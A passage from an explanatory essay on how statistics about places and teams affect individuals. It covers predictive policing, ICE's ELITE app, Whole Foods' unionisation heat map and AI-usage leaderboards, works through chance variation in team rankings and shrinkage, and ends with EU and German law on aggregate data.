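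According to El-Badry and Swanson (2007), in *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*, the Census Bureau broke no law. Privacy International's *US census data on Arab-Americans given to Department of Homeland Security* reports that the Bureau's deputy director said it worried about how others would use its information but had no authority to decide who got it. After the documents became public, both the Bureau and the customs agency tightened their policies on such requests.

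A Bureau analyst did not ask what the zip code file was for until April 2004, four months after sending it. If the analyst had asked beforehand, the Bureau could have offered a list of languages for each major airport instead. Whoever approves a report can likewise compare the detail a reader requests with the detail the stated purpose needs.

### Police patrols and the records they produce

Some police forces use software to decide which places to patrol. The best-known product, PredPol, used the type, place and time of past crimes to predict where the next ones would happen. Its maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

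In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as in other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The algorithm would have sent officers mostly to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, even though surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates.

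A small difference in old records can grow quickly. Suppose two districts, East and West, have the same amount of drug use, but police have recorded 12 offences in East and ten in West because they patrolled East a little more. Each day, software sends one extra patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and that patrol records two more in whichever district it visits. After 30 days, East has 72 recorded offences and West still has ten. Someone relying on these records would conclude that East has about seven times as much drug crime as West.

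Lum and Isaac tested this feedback loop in a second experiment. They assumed officers would find extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added this crime to the records. The algorithm then predicted more crime in the same places.

PredPol replied that it did not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws more strictly in some neighbourhoods than in others, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. That is a fair objection to treating the Oakland result as a test of the product. The feedback loop is weaker for burglary, since victims often report it whether or not a patrol is nearby. Patrols may also deter burglars, which would reduce recorded burglaries and send officers elsewhere. But victims in some areas trust the police less and are less likely to report burglaries, so the records are not equally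 accurate everywhere.

Later audits used PredPol's real predictions. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from 2018. Fewer than 100, or less than half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that was reported later. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the audit covered only places officers had not visited, because a patrol might have prevented the crime. The result is poor, but we would need a police analyst's success rate on the same task to judge whether the software was worse than an analyst. An earlier data release from The Markup shows that 75% of Plainfield's public housing was in areas that the software targeted more than the median area.

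PredPol's founders compared the company's software with human analysts in Los Angeles. Their study, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), found that the overall rate of arrests of people of colour was about the same whether the software or the analysts chose where to patrol. This is reasonable evidence that the software did not add to the existing disparity there, but it doesn't show that the existing patrols were fair. A department could still use the software to continue an unfair pattern.

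Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, but police have not abandoned place-based prediction. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, 2026) describes a system that the police demonstrated in November. In the United States, the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the results of predictive policing mixed but still sees promise in it (*What Works in American Policing Part 6*, 2026). The institute treats predicting places as an extension of hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers in the few places where crime clusters and has some of the strongest evidence in criminology behind it.

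### ICE's ELITE app

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses an app called ELITE, built by the software company Palantir, that combines area targeting with files on individuals. 404 Media's *'ELITE'* reported in January 2026 that the app shows possible deportation targets on a map, provides a dossier on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources.

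Each pin on the map therefore comes from records about an individual. At the level of the area, officers look at how many pins are close together. An ICE official, quoted in Skinner's *Repression as a service* (2026), testified that officers would go to "a more dense population" rather than to a house with one pin and perhaps a 10% chance that the person lived there.

Many unreliable addresses in the same building can together give officers a good reason to visit it. If a building has 30 pins, each with a 10% chance of being right, then on average three of the pinned people live there. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 96%. Officers still don't know which of the 30 people live there, and when they visit, they may encounter anyone else who lives in the building.

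Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports testimony in a federal court case that the app, ELITE, mapped people with an "immigration nexus". The term could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, and it could include people who had since become citizens. Testimony also described the app's leads as generally "not accurate".

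In the operation at the centre of the case, ICE sent a team to an apartment complex in Woodburn after receiving intelligence from its Portland office. One officer called the complex "target rich" because several vehicles there had owners with a criminal or immigration connection. The officers then checked individual number plates and followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. An officer also photographed a woman and ran her face through another app twice, which returned a "similar person" the first time and someone else the second. The judge found that officers had chosen Woodburn and similar towns because many farm workers lived there.

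DHS, ICE's parent department, describes ELITE much more narrowly. According to its *AI Use Case Inventory*, language models extract addresses from records such as warrants, the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", and officers check them before acting. On this basis, DHS decided that ELITE was not a high-impact use of AI, a classification that would have required stricter risk management. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) points out that DHS's description conflicts with the officers' testimony.

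Both descriptions could be accurate if DHS was describing only the part that uses a language model. The inventory would then be a poor basis for judging the app, because the officers were using the whole map. An assessor should ask what people do with a tool's output as well as what its AI component produces.

Outsiders still know little about how accurate ELITE is. The advocacy group Just Futures Law has sued for ICE's records on it, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE*. But five ICE officials told Loftus (2026), for *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that every deportation officer gets a phone with ELITE on it. Some new officers could use it before ICE finished their background checks.

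### Car insurance priced by neighbourhood

Insurers can apply a result about a neighbourhood to the people who live there, because customers give their address when they ask for a quote. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports compared car insurance premiums with average payouts on claims in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. They found that some large insurers charged up to 30% more in mostly minority zip codes than in other zip codes with similar payouts. The insurance industry disputed the method.

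Even when an insurer prices an area accurately, careful drivers there pay for their neighbours' accidents. Suppose 6% of drivers in one district and 4% in another make a claim each year, and the average claim costs the same in both. An insurer that prices by district will charge 50% more in the first, including to the 94% who make no claim. Some of this is unavoidable, since insurance shares costs among people who might have an accident. The 2017 finding is harder to defend because differences in average payouts did not explain the higher prices.

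That investigation relied on group figures too. Without average premiums and payouts for each zip code, a driver who thought their premium was unfair would have had little to compare it with.

### Does targeting places avoid profiling people?

PredPol claimed to "eliminate profiling concerns", according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. Its software used no information about individuals, which does avoid one kind of harm. Chicago's police used a different algorithm to list people rated likely to be involved in violence. Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no record of violence, learned he was on the list when an officer came to his home to warn him. Software that ranks only places would not have listed him.

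But where people live can be a proxy for traits such as race. In a hypothetical town of 200 Black and 800 white residents, the software selects an area where 120 of the Black residents and 80 of the white residents live. A Black resident is then six times as likely as a white resident to live under extra patrols (60% against 10%), although the software has no data on race.

Software that does not profile anyone can still lead to profiling by the officers who follow it. A parked patrol car may deter a burglar without singling anyone out. But if the officers stop people, they have to choose whom to stop, and they have a reason to suspect everyone there because of the software's prediction. In Plainfield, the software's predictions rarely matched a reported crime.

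Residents of a violent area may still want the patrols, because they are more likely to be victims and would have less protection if the town spread its officers evenly. They have a stronger case against searches of passers-by than against every use of a crime map.

Figures about an area can also be used to help the people in it. In March 2021 California set aside 40% of its Covid-19 vaccine doses for people in its most disadvantaged zip codes. A healthy, wealthy person living in one might have got a dose early, which would have done little harm. A poor person in a richer zip code might have had to wait longer, which would have been a more serious mistake. A city can also send food inspectors to districts with many reports of food poisoning, where the owner of a clean kitchen loses an hour to an inspection. Anderson and Seltzer accept that using statistics to distribute burdens and benefits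 does not normally raise a special ethical problem, even though some people lose by it. They object when an authority uses the same tables to find people it regards as suspects.

### Questions to ask before releasing an area figure

Suppose a health charity runs a language model over messages to its helpline. The charity finds neighbourhoods where many people avoid hospitals because they fear deportation, and it wants to publish a map of them so that clinics can send mobile teams. Every neighbourhood is large, and the map passes the checks for leaks.

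An immigration officer could use this group's label to find the people in it, by watching the mobile clinic or waiting at a bus stop. A label such as "people who write short messages and rarely work on Fridays" would be much harder to use without the file behind it. The charity should test its own label by giving a colleague the map and asking how they would find somebody in the group.

It also has to ask who has power over these people. Immigration officers can read a public map as easily as a clinic can, and unlike the clinic, they can deport people. It has to consider who might see the data later, too. Congress lifted the confidentiality of the 1940 census less than two years after the count, and an authority may later demand the detailed map if the charity keeps it.

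If the map is wrong, a clinic wastes a journey, but an officer may detain someone who has the right to stay. Rush (2026), in *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's a risk*, reports that the authorities held one man for three weeks although he had a valid work permit. Nothing connects his arrest to ELITE, but it shows the harm this kind of mistake can do. A correct guess could harm a patient even more, so making the map more accurate would not make it safe to publish.

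The charity could instead give each clinic only the figures for its own area, publish one total for the county, and delete the detailed map once the clinics have planned their routes. This would make it harder for other groups to check the findings or campaign for better services, but the charity should accept that because the people on the map are easy to find and some readers could detain them.

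## When group results are used to rank and discipline workers

A manager with a report on teams already knows who is in each team, whereas an immigration officer with a map of neighbourhoods still has to find the people in them. The manager often also has a say in team members' pay, hours and workload. A team's figure can therefore affect its members even if nobody works out which of them the model flagged.

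### How a team's figure reaches its members

Suppose the firm's report shows four flags in a team of ten, or 40%, when the rate for the whole firm is 17%. The director tells every manager to get their team down to 20% by the summer. This team's manager doesn't know whose flags they are, so she pressures everyone by asking each member about their plans and telling the team to be more positive in the group chat. Since the model works from messages, cheerful wording could lower the figure while the same people keep applying for jobs.

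Colleagues may also pressure each other if money depends on the figure. If the firm pays a €500 bonus to each member of a team with at most 20% of its members flagged, a team of ten with two flags would lose €5,000 by getting a third. If someone on that team complains in the chat about her workload, the other nine may tell her to keep quiet to protect the bonus, even though the model may not have flagged her.

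A high figure can also lead the firm to look at names. HR could open the file of individual flags for any team above 30%. Ana would then lose her anonymity because of her colleagues' results, even if she had no flag herself.

The firm could instead treat the team as a single unit, by cutting its training budget, giving its shifts to another team or choosing it first for redundancies. This would hurt every member, even a newcomer like Carla. Members could not defend themselves as they could against an accusation of poor work, because the firm would have made no claim about any of them individually.

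### The Whole Foods heat map

In April 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, a US grocery chain owned by Amazon, was scoring each of its 510 stores on how likely the employees were to unionise. The company displayed the scores on a map. According to Computer Weekly, Whole Foods calculated the scores from more than two dozen measures in three areas, called "external risks", "store risks" and "team member sentiment".

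The external measures included the size of local union membership, the distance to the nearest union and the number of labour-law complaints, according to a repost of the article's text, *Amazon-owned whole foods tracks employees with heat map tool*. The store measures included average pay, total sales and an index of racial and ethnic diversity. *Solidarity and diversity* (2020), a forum post that quotes the same article, adds that the riskier stores had lower pay, less diversity and higher sales. Common Dreams (2020) reported that Whole Foods also counted staff turnover, safety violations and calls to an HR tip line.

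Nearly all of these measures describe a store or its surroundings, so removing one cashier's records would hardly change the score. The map would therefore probably pass the leave-one-out test for almost every employee. But a cashier with no interest in unions would still get the same extra attention as an organiser who works in that store.

Whole Foods said in an internal document that finding risky stores early allowed "resources to be funneled to the highest need locations", according to Gizmodo Australia. But Inverse's *Whole Foods is tracking which stores are most likely to unionize* notes that the company did not specify what the resources were. They could have been pay rises and safety repairs, which employees would welcome, or consultants hired to talk employees out of joining a union. The map would look the same in either case, so whoever approves such a map needs to know what happens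 to a store with a bad score.

Some of the measures could also discourage employees from reporting problems. If calls to the tip line made a store look riskier, its manager would have a reason to persuade staff not to call.

### Removing names from Productivity Score

Later in 2020, Microsoft was testing Productivity Score, a tool that rated how a company used Microsoft's software. It scored the company out of 800, with up to 100 points in each of eight categories, such as meetings, teamwork and network connectivity. The test version also showed what each named user had done over 28 days. The researcher Wolfie Christl objected that managers could see, for example, the number of days on which an employee had sent emails, according to ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*.

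After about a week of criticism, Microsoft (2020) removed the names. Five of the categories would cover only the organisation as a whole. The other three, which help IT staff fix faulty apps, devices and connections, would still identify individual devices. A laptop usually has only one user, so this data could sometimes identify a person, though it is more about the laptop's faults than the user's work.

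A single figure for a whole company protects employees much better than a figure for each team, because managers can't use it to compare teams. It is also less useful, because a company that learns its staff spend too long in meetings can't tell which department needs help. Removing names from one product left open how employers may use figures about small groups, since Microsoft's Viva Insights can still report on groups of five.

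### Counting how much AI people use

Some employers now measure how much their staff use AI, often by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and in early 2026 token counts began to appear on internal leaderboards.

The best-known leaderboard, Kirorank at Amazon, ranked people rather than teams. It compared each developer's token use, and some developers ran pointless AI tasks to climb the list, Green reported in *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Amazon shut it down and said that a group of employees had built it to raise awareness of AI and that it had never been an official tool. The company now prefers to measure how regularly developers use AI to write useful code.

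Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but one employee said "Managers are looking at it," according to The Decoder's *Tokenmaxxing spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* describes another employee who inflated their ranking after hearing in a performance review that they used AI too little. Amazon restricted access to team-wide statistics so that only the employee and their manager could see the employee's data, NeuronFeed's *Amazon employees tokenmaxxing to hit AI usage targets on internal leaderboards* reports. This stops colleagues from comparing scores, but the manager, who has the most power over the employee, still sees the data.

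People can feel the same pressure without a leaderboard. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they asked AI questions the documentation already answered and had it build features they never intended to use. They did this because internal dashboards tracked AI use and they did not want to look like a low user. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that a Meta employee built a leaderboard ranking about 85,000 colleagues, and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

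In October 2026 Amazon's senior engineers returned to the subject in a memo to staff, which Terkowitz (2026) introduced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They called measures such as token use "deeply flawed" but said the measures correlate well with the output that matters. The correlation doesn't show that AI caused the extra output, since strong teams may also be quicker to try new tools.

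As Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, the memo tells managers to find out why teams around the 10th percentile of AI adoption are not using AI effectively, and to check whether teams around the 90th percentile deliver more in return for their heavy use. But some teams will always rank near the bottom. If Amazon had 1,000 teams that all used AI well, 100 of them would still be in the lowest tenth. Peakon's "severe" label has the same flaw.

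Under the memo, engineers who find that AI does not help with their work should also document why and raise it with their manager. This safeguard is sensible, but the engineer's low use would still pull down the team's figure. Neely (2026) writes in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that "negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted." A manager whose team is near the bottom may find it easier to tell the engineer to use the tools anyway. According to Tilo, the memo does not specify whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions.

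### How many employers discipline staff with software

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. On average, 14% reported that their firm used software to sanction poor performance, and 23% that it used software to reward good performance. These averages hide a huge gap between the United States and the four European countries in the survey, as Stan (2026) shows in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*:

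| Firms that use software to | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Show a performance leaderboard to other staff | about 50% | 7% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Monitor the speed of work | 72% | 15% |

In Japan, the sixth country, 1% of firms used software for sanctions. The 14% is a simple average of the six countries, so most of it comes from the United States. The OECD suggests that regulation, negotiations with staff and people's attitudes may help explain why some tools are less common.

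The survey does not separate data about teams from data about individuals. A manager who reported that the firm used software to sanction poor performance might have meant a warning to one person who missed a target, or a smaller bonus for a whole department. The OECD's definition also covers tools that only collect data and tools that don't use AI. The survey is good evidence that American employers commonly use software in discipline, but it doesn't show how often the process starts with a team's figure.

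The survey also predates many of the tools now on sale, since the managers answered between June and August 2024. Employers with newer AI tools can analyse many more messages for tone, but managers still have to work out why a team's tone has dropped. If a manager assumes that one difficult person is the cause, the team's figure has led to an accusation against an individual, even though the software did not single anyone out.

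### Why the worst team may only be unlucky

Suppose all 20 of the firm's teams of ten are equally content and equally well managed, and every employee has the same 17% chance of a flag. The teams will still get different figures. The standard error measures how far a team's figure typically falls from 17% by chance. For a team of *n* people it is:

√(0.17 × 0.83 / *n*)

That is about 12 percentage points for a team of ten and about 4 for a team of 100. If flags fall independently, the 20 teams of ten would look like this on average:

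| Flags in a team of ten | Chance for one team | Expected number of teams out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3.1 |
| 1 | 32% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 29% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 16% | 3.2 |
| 4 or more | 7% | 1.5 |

Each team has about a 92.6% chance of getting fewer than four flags, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.926^20, or about 21%. That leaves about a 79% chance that at least one team shows 40% or more, even though no team has a problem that the others lack. The director will almost always have a "worst" manager to call in, and will congratulate about three managers whose teams got no flags.

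The count of flags is exact because the report covers the whole team, not a sample, but what the count means is uncertain. A director who uses it to judge a manager assumes that something about the team produced the flags and would produce them again.

Flags may not be independent, since everyone on a support team deals with the same angry customers. Differences between teams would then be larger than in the table, but the manager is not to blame for angry customers or bad luck.

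Small teams also tend to land at the top and bottom of a ranking. If each member has the same 17% chance, a team of ten will often come out at 0% or 40%, but a team of 100 almost never will. If the firm rewards managers for the best figures and punishes them for the worst, managers of small teams will get most of both.

Chance can also make discipline look effective. Say the director reprimands the manager of a team with four flags. If chance alone decides next quarter's flags, there is a 93% probability that the team will have fewer than four, and the director may conclude that the reprimand worked. A team praised for having no flags has an 84% chance of getting at least one, so praise will seem to make managers complacent. After a few quarters, the director could come to believe that harsh management works, even though the changes were random. In practice the model would flag some of the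 same people again, so the figures would return towards the average more slowly.

### Moving figures towards the average and showing ranges

One remedy is to publish an estimate between the team's own figure and the firm's average, which statisticians call shrinkage. The less reliable the team's figure is, the closer the estimate moves to the average:

estimate = *w* × team's figure + (1 − *w*) × firm's average

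The weight *w* depends on how much teams truly differ compared with how much chance makes them differ. If V is the variance of the true differences between teams and SE is the standard error, then *w* = V / (V + SE²). If the true differences have a standard deviation of six percentage points, V is 36. For a team of ten, SE² is about 141, so *w* is about 0.2. For a team of 100, SE² is about 14, so *w* is about 0.72.

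A team of ten with four flags would then get an estimate of about 22% instead of 40%. A team of 100 with 40 flags would get about 34%, because so many flags are much harder to explain by chance. Shrinkage can also change the ranking. A team of ten with five flags has a higher raw rate than a team of 100 with 30 flags (50% against 30%) but a lower estimate (24% against 26%).

Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of the firm's own 20 teams. They are all the same size, so every figure moves towards the average by the same proportion and the worst team stays the worst. Shrinkage also hides some real problems. If something has gone badly wrong in one team, an estimate of 22% may not prompt anyone to look into it.

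The firm also has to estimate how much its teams truly differ. It can subtract the variance that chance would produce from the variance of the published figures, but with only 20 small teams the estimate is very rough. It could easily be zero, in which case every team would get the firm's average and a report by team would be pointless.

Another remedy is to publish a range with each figure. By a standard method, a team with four flags out of ten has a 95% range of about 17% to 69% for its underlying rate, and a team with none out of ten has a range of 0% to 28%. These ranges overlap, so a manager can see that even the best and worst figures in the report may not reflect a real difference. For 40 flags out of 100, the range is 31% to 50%, which is clearly above the firm's average.

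Ranges do not prevent false alarms when the director looks through 20 teams for the worst one. If all the teams are alike, there is a 29% chance that at least one has five or more flags, and about a 5% chance that at least one has six or more. If the firm required managers to explain only figures of six or more, it would miss most of the serious cases. For example, if each member of a team had a 40% chance of leaving, four times the rate for the firm, the model, with its usual error rates, would flag about 38% of them on average. The team would reach six flags only about 13% of the time.

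No choice of threshold solves this, because a team of ten provides too little information. The firm could merge similar teams, which can also protect small counts, or combine results over time. However, a year of monthly reports on the same ten people provides less than 12 times as much information as a single report. If neither option is practical, managers can still use a high figure as a reason to talk to a team, but the firm should not use it to rank or punish anyone.

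### When feedback to a team might help

Employers have good reasons to look for struggling teams. Suppose a reorganisation doubles the number of customers one department handles. Its members may be afraid to complain, and their manager may not want to admit they cannot cope. If a report shows the change to someone above the manager, the department could get more staff. A report could also help expose a bully whom no one dares to name.

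Caitlin Collins of the software company Betterworks told Green that managers should watch for changes from week to week or month to month, such as less focus on a project. But before concluding that an employee has lost interest, Collins asks whether the team has too many assignments and what has changed for that person. Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at Qualtrics, recommended that managers spend an hour with their team discussing what its feedback means and what to do about it. Both work for companies that sell such tools, but their advice would reduce the harm the tools can do.

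In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought that software had improved their decisions. Yet nearly two-thirds of those who used it had at least one concern, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Managers are better placed to judge whether they can decide faster than whether their decisions are fair to their staff.

Experiments suggest that the kind of feedback matters. *Rethinking worker motivation* (Asri and Asri, 2026) reports a large online experiment in which bonuses for top performers and negative feedback both reduced productivity, while positive feedback had no measurable effect. Research described by the Gies College of Business (2026) found that employees trusted each other more when leaderboards ranked them by how often they praised colleagues than when leaderboards ranked them by how often they received praise. One of the researchers, Vandenberg,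 thinks that ranking people by the praise they receive makes them suspect that a helpful colleague just wants a higher rank.

These studies ranked or rewarded individuals, so they are only indirect evidence about reports on teams. A bonus for the team with the fewest flags could create similar suspicion, because a colleague who asks how you are might be asking out of worry about the bonus. Colleagues would not have that motive if the results led only to a conversation about workload, with no prize or penalty attached.

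The firm could test whether its report helps by giving it to the managers of ten randomly chosen teams, about half the firm, and comparing how many people leave each half. But with 100 people in each half, it would expect only about ten to leave, and chance could easily hide a drop from ten to eight. To detect a drop of that size reliably, it would need more than 3,000 people in each half. With 204 employees, the firm would learn more by asking both halves, after six months, whether their workload had improved and whether anyone had pressed them to sound happier.

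## Finding the rules that apply and limiting use

A director who tells managers to cut their teams' flags may not break any privacy law, because most privacy laws cover only information about identifiable people and the director's figures describe teams. But those laws may apply once a manager uses a team's figure to decide something about Ana, and labour and discrimination law can apply even if the figure stays anonymous.

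### When a group figure is personal data in the EU

The GDPR covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, information is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody could identify the person it relates to by means they are reasonably likely to use.

Information can relate to a person by its content, purpose or effect. An employee's file relates to her by its content. The value of a house relates to its owner by its purpose if a tax office uses it to calculate his bill. The EDPB's example of effect is location data that a company collects to plan taxi routes but that also shows when drivers take breaks. Information about a department can relate to its members in the same ways. Paragraph 17 adds that totals may relate to an individual if somebody could extract facts about that individual from them.

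Whether a person can be identified from data depends on who holds it. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data need not be personal data for a recipient who cannot trace the people behind the codes. But the Board still had to tell the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the Board could identify them when it collected the data. A firm that sends coded staff records to a consultant likewise has to tell its staff, even if the consultant cannot identify them.

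The EDPB then gives three criteria for testing data:

- No Record Isolation: no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to other data about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail one need a closer look, but may still turn out to be anonymous.

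For reports on groups, the last criterion matters most. Under paragraphs 67 to 71, an inference is specific if it is about one identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, must rely on the data under test, and must not be something a reader could get from general knowledge or "data about the population at large". In example 13, somebody reads that green is a popular colour and concludes that Connor likes green. Only the conclusion is personal data about Connor.

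Footnote 43 gives the leave-one-out test as a way to tell the difference. The next footnote adds that a person's own record should change the reader's belief enough that "an action could turn" on it. Ana's manager would put her chance of leaving at 17% from her colleagues' flags alone and at 20% from the real figure. If the manager stops paying for training once that chance reaches 15%, Ana loses hers either way, but if the cutoff is 18%, she loses it because of her own messages.

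The firm should be careful about relying on the exception for populations. The EDPB defines the population at large as a large group whose characteristics have been extrapolated from a sample, with no remaining connection to the individuals. A team of ten is not large, and the firm analysed every member's messages rather than a sample. A study of 50,000 employees at other companies would fit the definition much better.

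### Publishing the figure and using it on a member

The status of the firm's figures therefore depends on what they show and what happens to them:

| What happens | Is it personal data? |
|---|---|
| The firm publishes its overall rate of 17% | No |
| A manager sees four flags in a team of ten and asks the team about workload | Probably not |
| A manager sees ten flags in a team of ten | Yes, about every member |
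| A manager uses the four flags to decide on Ana's training | Arguably, because of the purpose |
| The manager records "Ana, 20% likely to leave" | The note is, even if the team's figure is not |

The training decision is hard to classify because two parts of the draft support different answers. Information about a department can relate to Ana if somebody uses it to evaluate her, and under paragraph 50, data clearly used to evaluate a specific individual are not anonymous. But a conclusion based on a general pattern does not count as a meaningful inference, so the figure could meet the No Inference criterion. A cautious firm would treat the figure as personal data as soon as anyone uses it on a named employee.

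Once the manager's note is in a computer or a personnel file, Ana can ask to see it, challenge its accuracy and possibly object to its use. If the manager only remembers the 20% and spends the money on someone else, there is no record for the GDPR to cover.

The draft leaves several people unprotected when findings are released. The loan applicant who was never in the bank's old records has rights over the bank's file on them, but no say over the study behind it. Carla cannot object to a figure about her new colleagues. The shoppers in Asgarinia's case would have rights when an official looked up their purchases, but not when the researchers published the 88% figure, and perhaps never if the government closed their shops instead.

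The EDPB's consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, and the wording may change before the EDPB adopts a final version. The final guidelines will replace the 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Organisations that judged their data anonymous under the old opinion before the new guidelines came out do not have to repeat the assessment, though the EDPB calls periodic checks good practice.

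The EU is negotiating whether to change its definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that under the proposal, data would not necessarily count as personal even if somebody could use them to identify an individual. The member states rejected that change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook*. According to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, final talks cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position, and its negotiations have stalled over a split in its largest party group.

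The change would probably make little difference to the firm, which knows who its own employees are. It might matter more to an outside company that receives coded data and uses them for its own purposes. But a supplier that only processes data on the firm's behalf has to treat the data as personal if they are personal for the firm.

### Statistics and scores in the GDPR

The GDPR lets organisations reuse personal data for statistics more freely than for most other purposes. Under Recital 162, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law, a use counts as statistical only if the result is aggregate data and nobody uses that result, or the data behind it, to support decisions about a particular person.

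If a firm tells employees that it analyses their messages only to produce statistics, it loses that justification when managers use the results to decide who gets training, even if it has not released anything. But recital 162 mentions only decisions about a particular person, so it does not stop the firm from cutting a whole team's budget.

The Court of Justice dealt with predictions about named people in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely someone is to repay a loan. It places the person in a group of people with similar characteristics and looks at how that group behaved. A woman whose loan application had failed asked to see the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation but kept the details secret.

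The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the lender could say it did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA could say it had not refused anyone a loan.

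EU law can apply to an inference about a population once somebody attaches it to a named person and others rely on it. The firm's individual flags could fall under this rule if HR drew strongly on them to choose people for redundancy. A 40% figure for a team is different because no individual has a score. If the software copied "40%" into each member's file, it would be doing much the same as SCHUFA, though the judgment does not settle that case.

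### Emotions and crime under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Amendments approved in June 2026 keep the Act's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). But the campaign network EDRi says in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that the changes weakened the Act before key safeguards fully applied.

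One ban covers AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the Commission concluded in its 2025 guidance that the ban does not cover software that judges emotion from written text. Under this ban, a call centre may not use AI to detect anger in its agents' voices, but it could still use AI to detect sadness in their emails.

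The ban has no exception for group results. If the call centre's software infers each agent's emotions but shows managers only the team average, it has still inferred the emotions of individuals. Software that measured the noise level of a whole room without assessing anyone in it would probably be outside the ban.

People who work through platforms such as delivery apps have broader protection under a directive that EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms may not use automated systems to process personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state, and this ban covers more than faces and voices. They also may not use these systems to process personal data to predict whether workers will join a union. The Whole Foods map would have been harder to judge under this rule, since most of its measures described stores.

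The AI Act also bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. A list of likely offenders like Chicago's could be illegal, depending on how the police made it. The ban generally doesn't cover software that ranks places, as PredPol did, because such software doesn't assess a person. The ban could apply if police then used someone's address to give that person a risk score, but it doesn't apply when an officer stops everybody on a street the software picked.

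### When German works councils have a say

Unlike the GDPR, German labour law can apply to figures that identify nobody. Employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed" as "suitable", so the rule applies even if the employer does not intend to monitor anyone.

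Case 1 ABR 21/84, decided on 18 February 1986, concerned equipment that recorded only a group's output. The court held that the works council still has a say if the pressure on the group reaches its individual members. This was so where a small, manageable group worked for group piece rates, so that each member's pay depended on what the group produced.

In case 1 ABR 6/94, decided on 26 July 1994, the court held that the pressure can also come from the size and organisation of a group and the kind of work it does. If the employer holds a small team jointly responsible for its results and colleagues can tell who is falling behind, they may push that person to keep up, even if the employer doesn't know who it is.

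The €500 bonus for teams with few flags would create this kind of pressure. A single figure for a company of 5,000 people probably would not, because hardly anyone could change it or work out who had changed it. The rulings set no maximum group size, so they might or might not cover teams of 30 or 40.

The firm would need its works council's agreement even without these rulings, because its model produces a flag for each named employee before anyone counts the flags. The rulings matter more for systems that record only a team's results. If an employer and its works council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, so the council does not have an absolute veto. In a workplace whose staff have never elected a council, nobody can exercise the right to withhold agreement.

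### Federal statistics and California's privacy law

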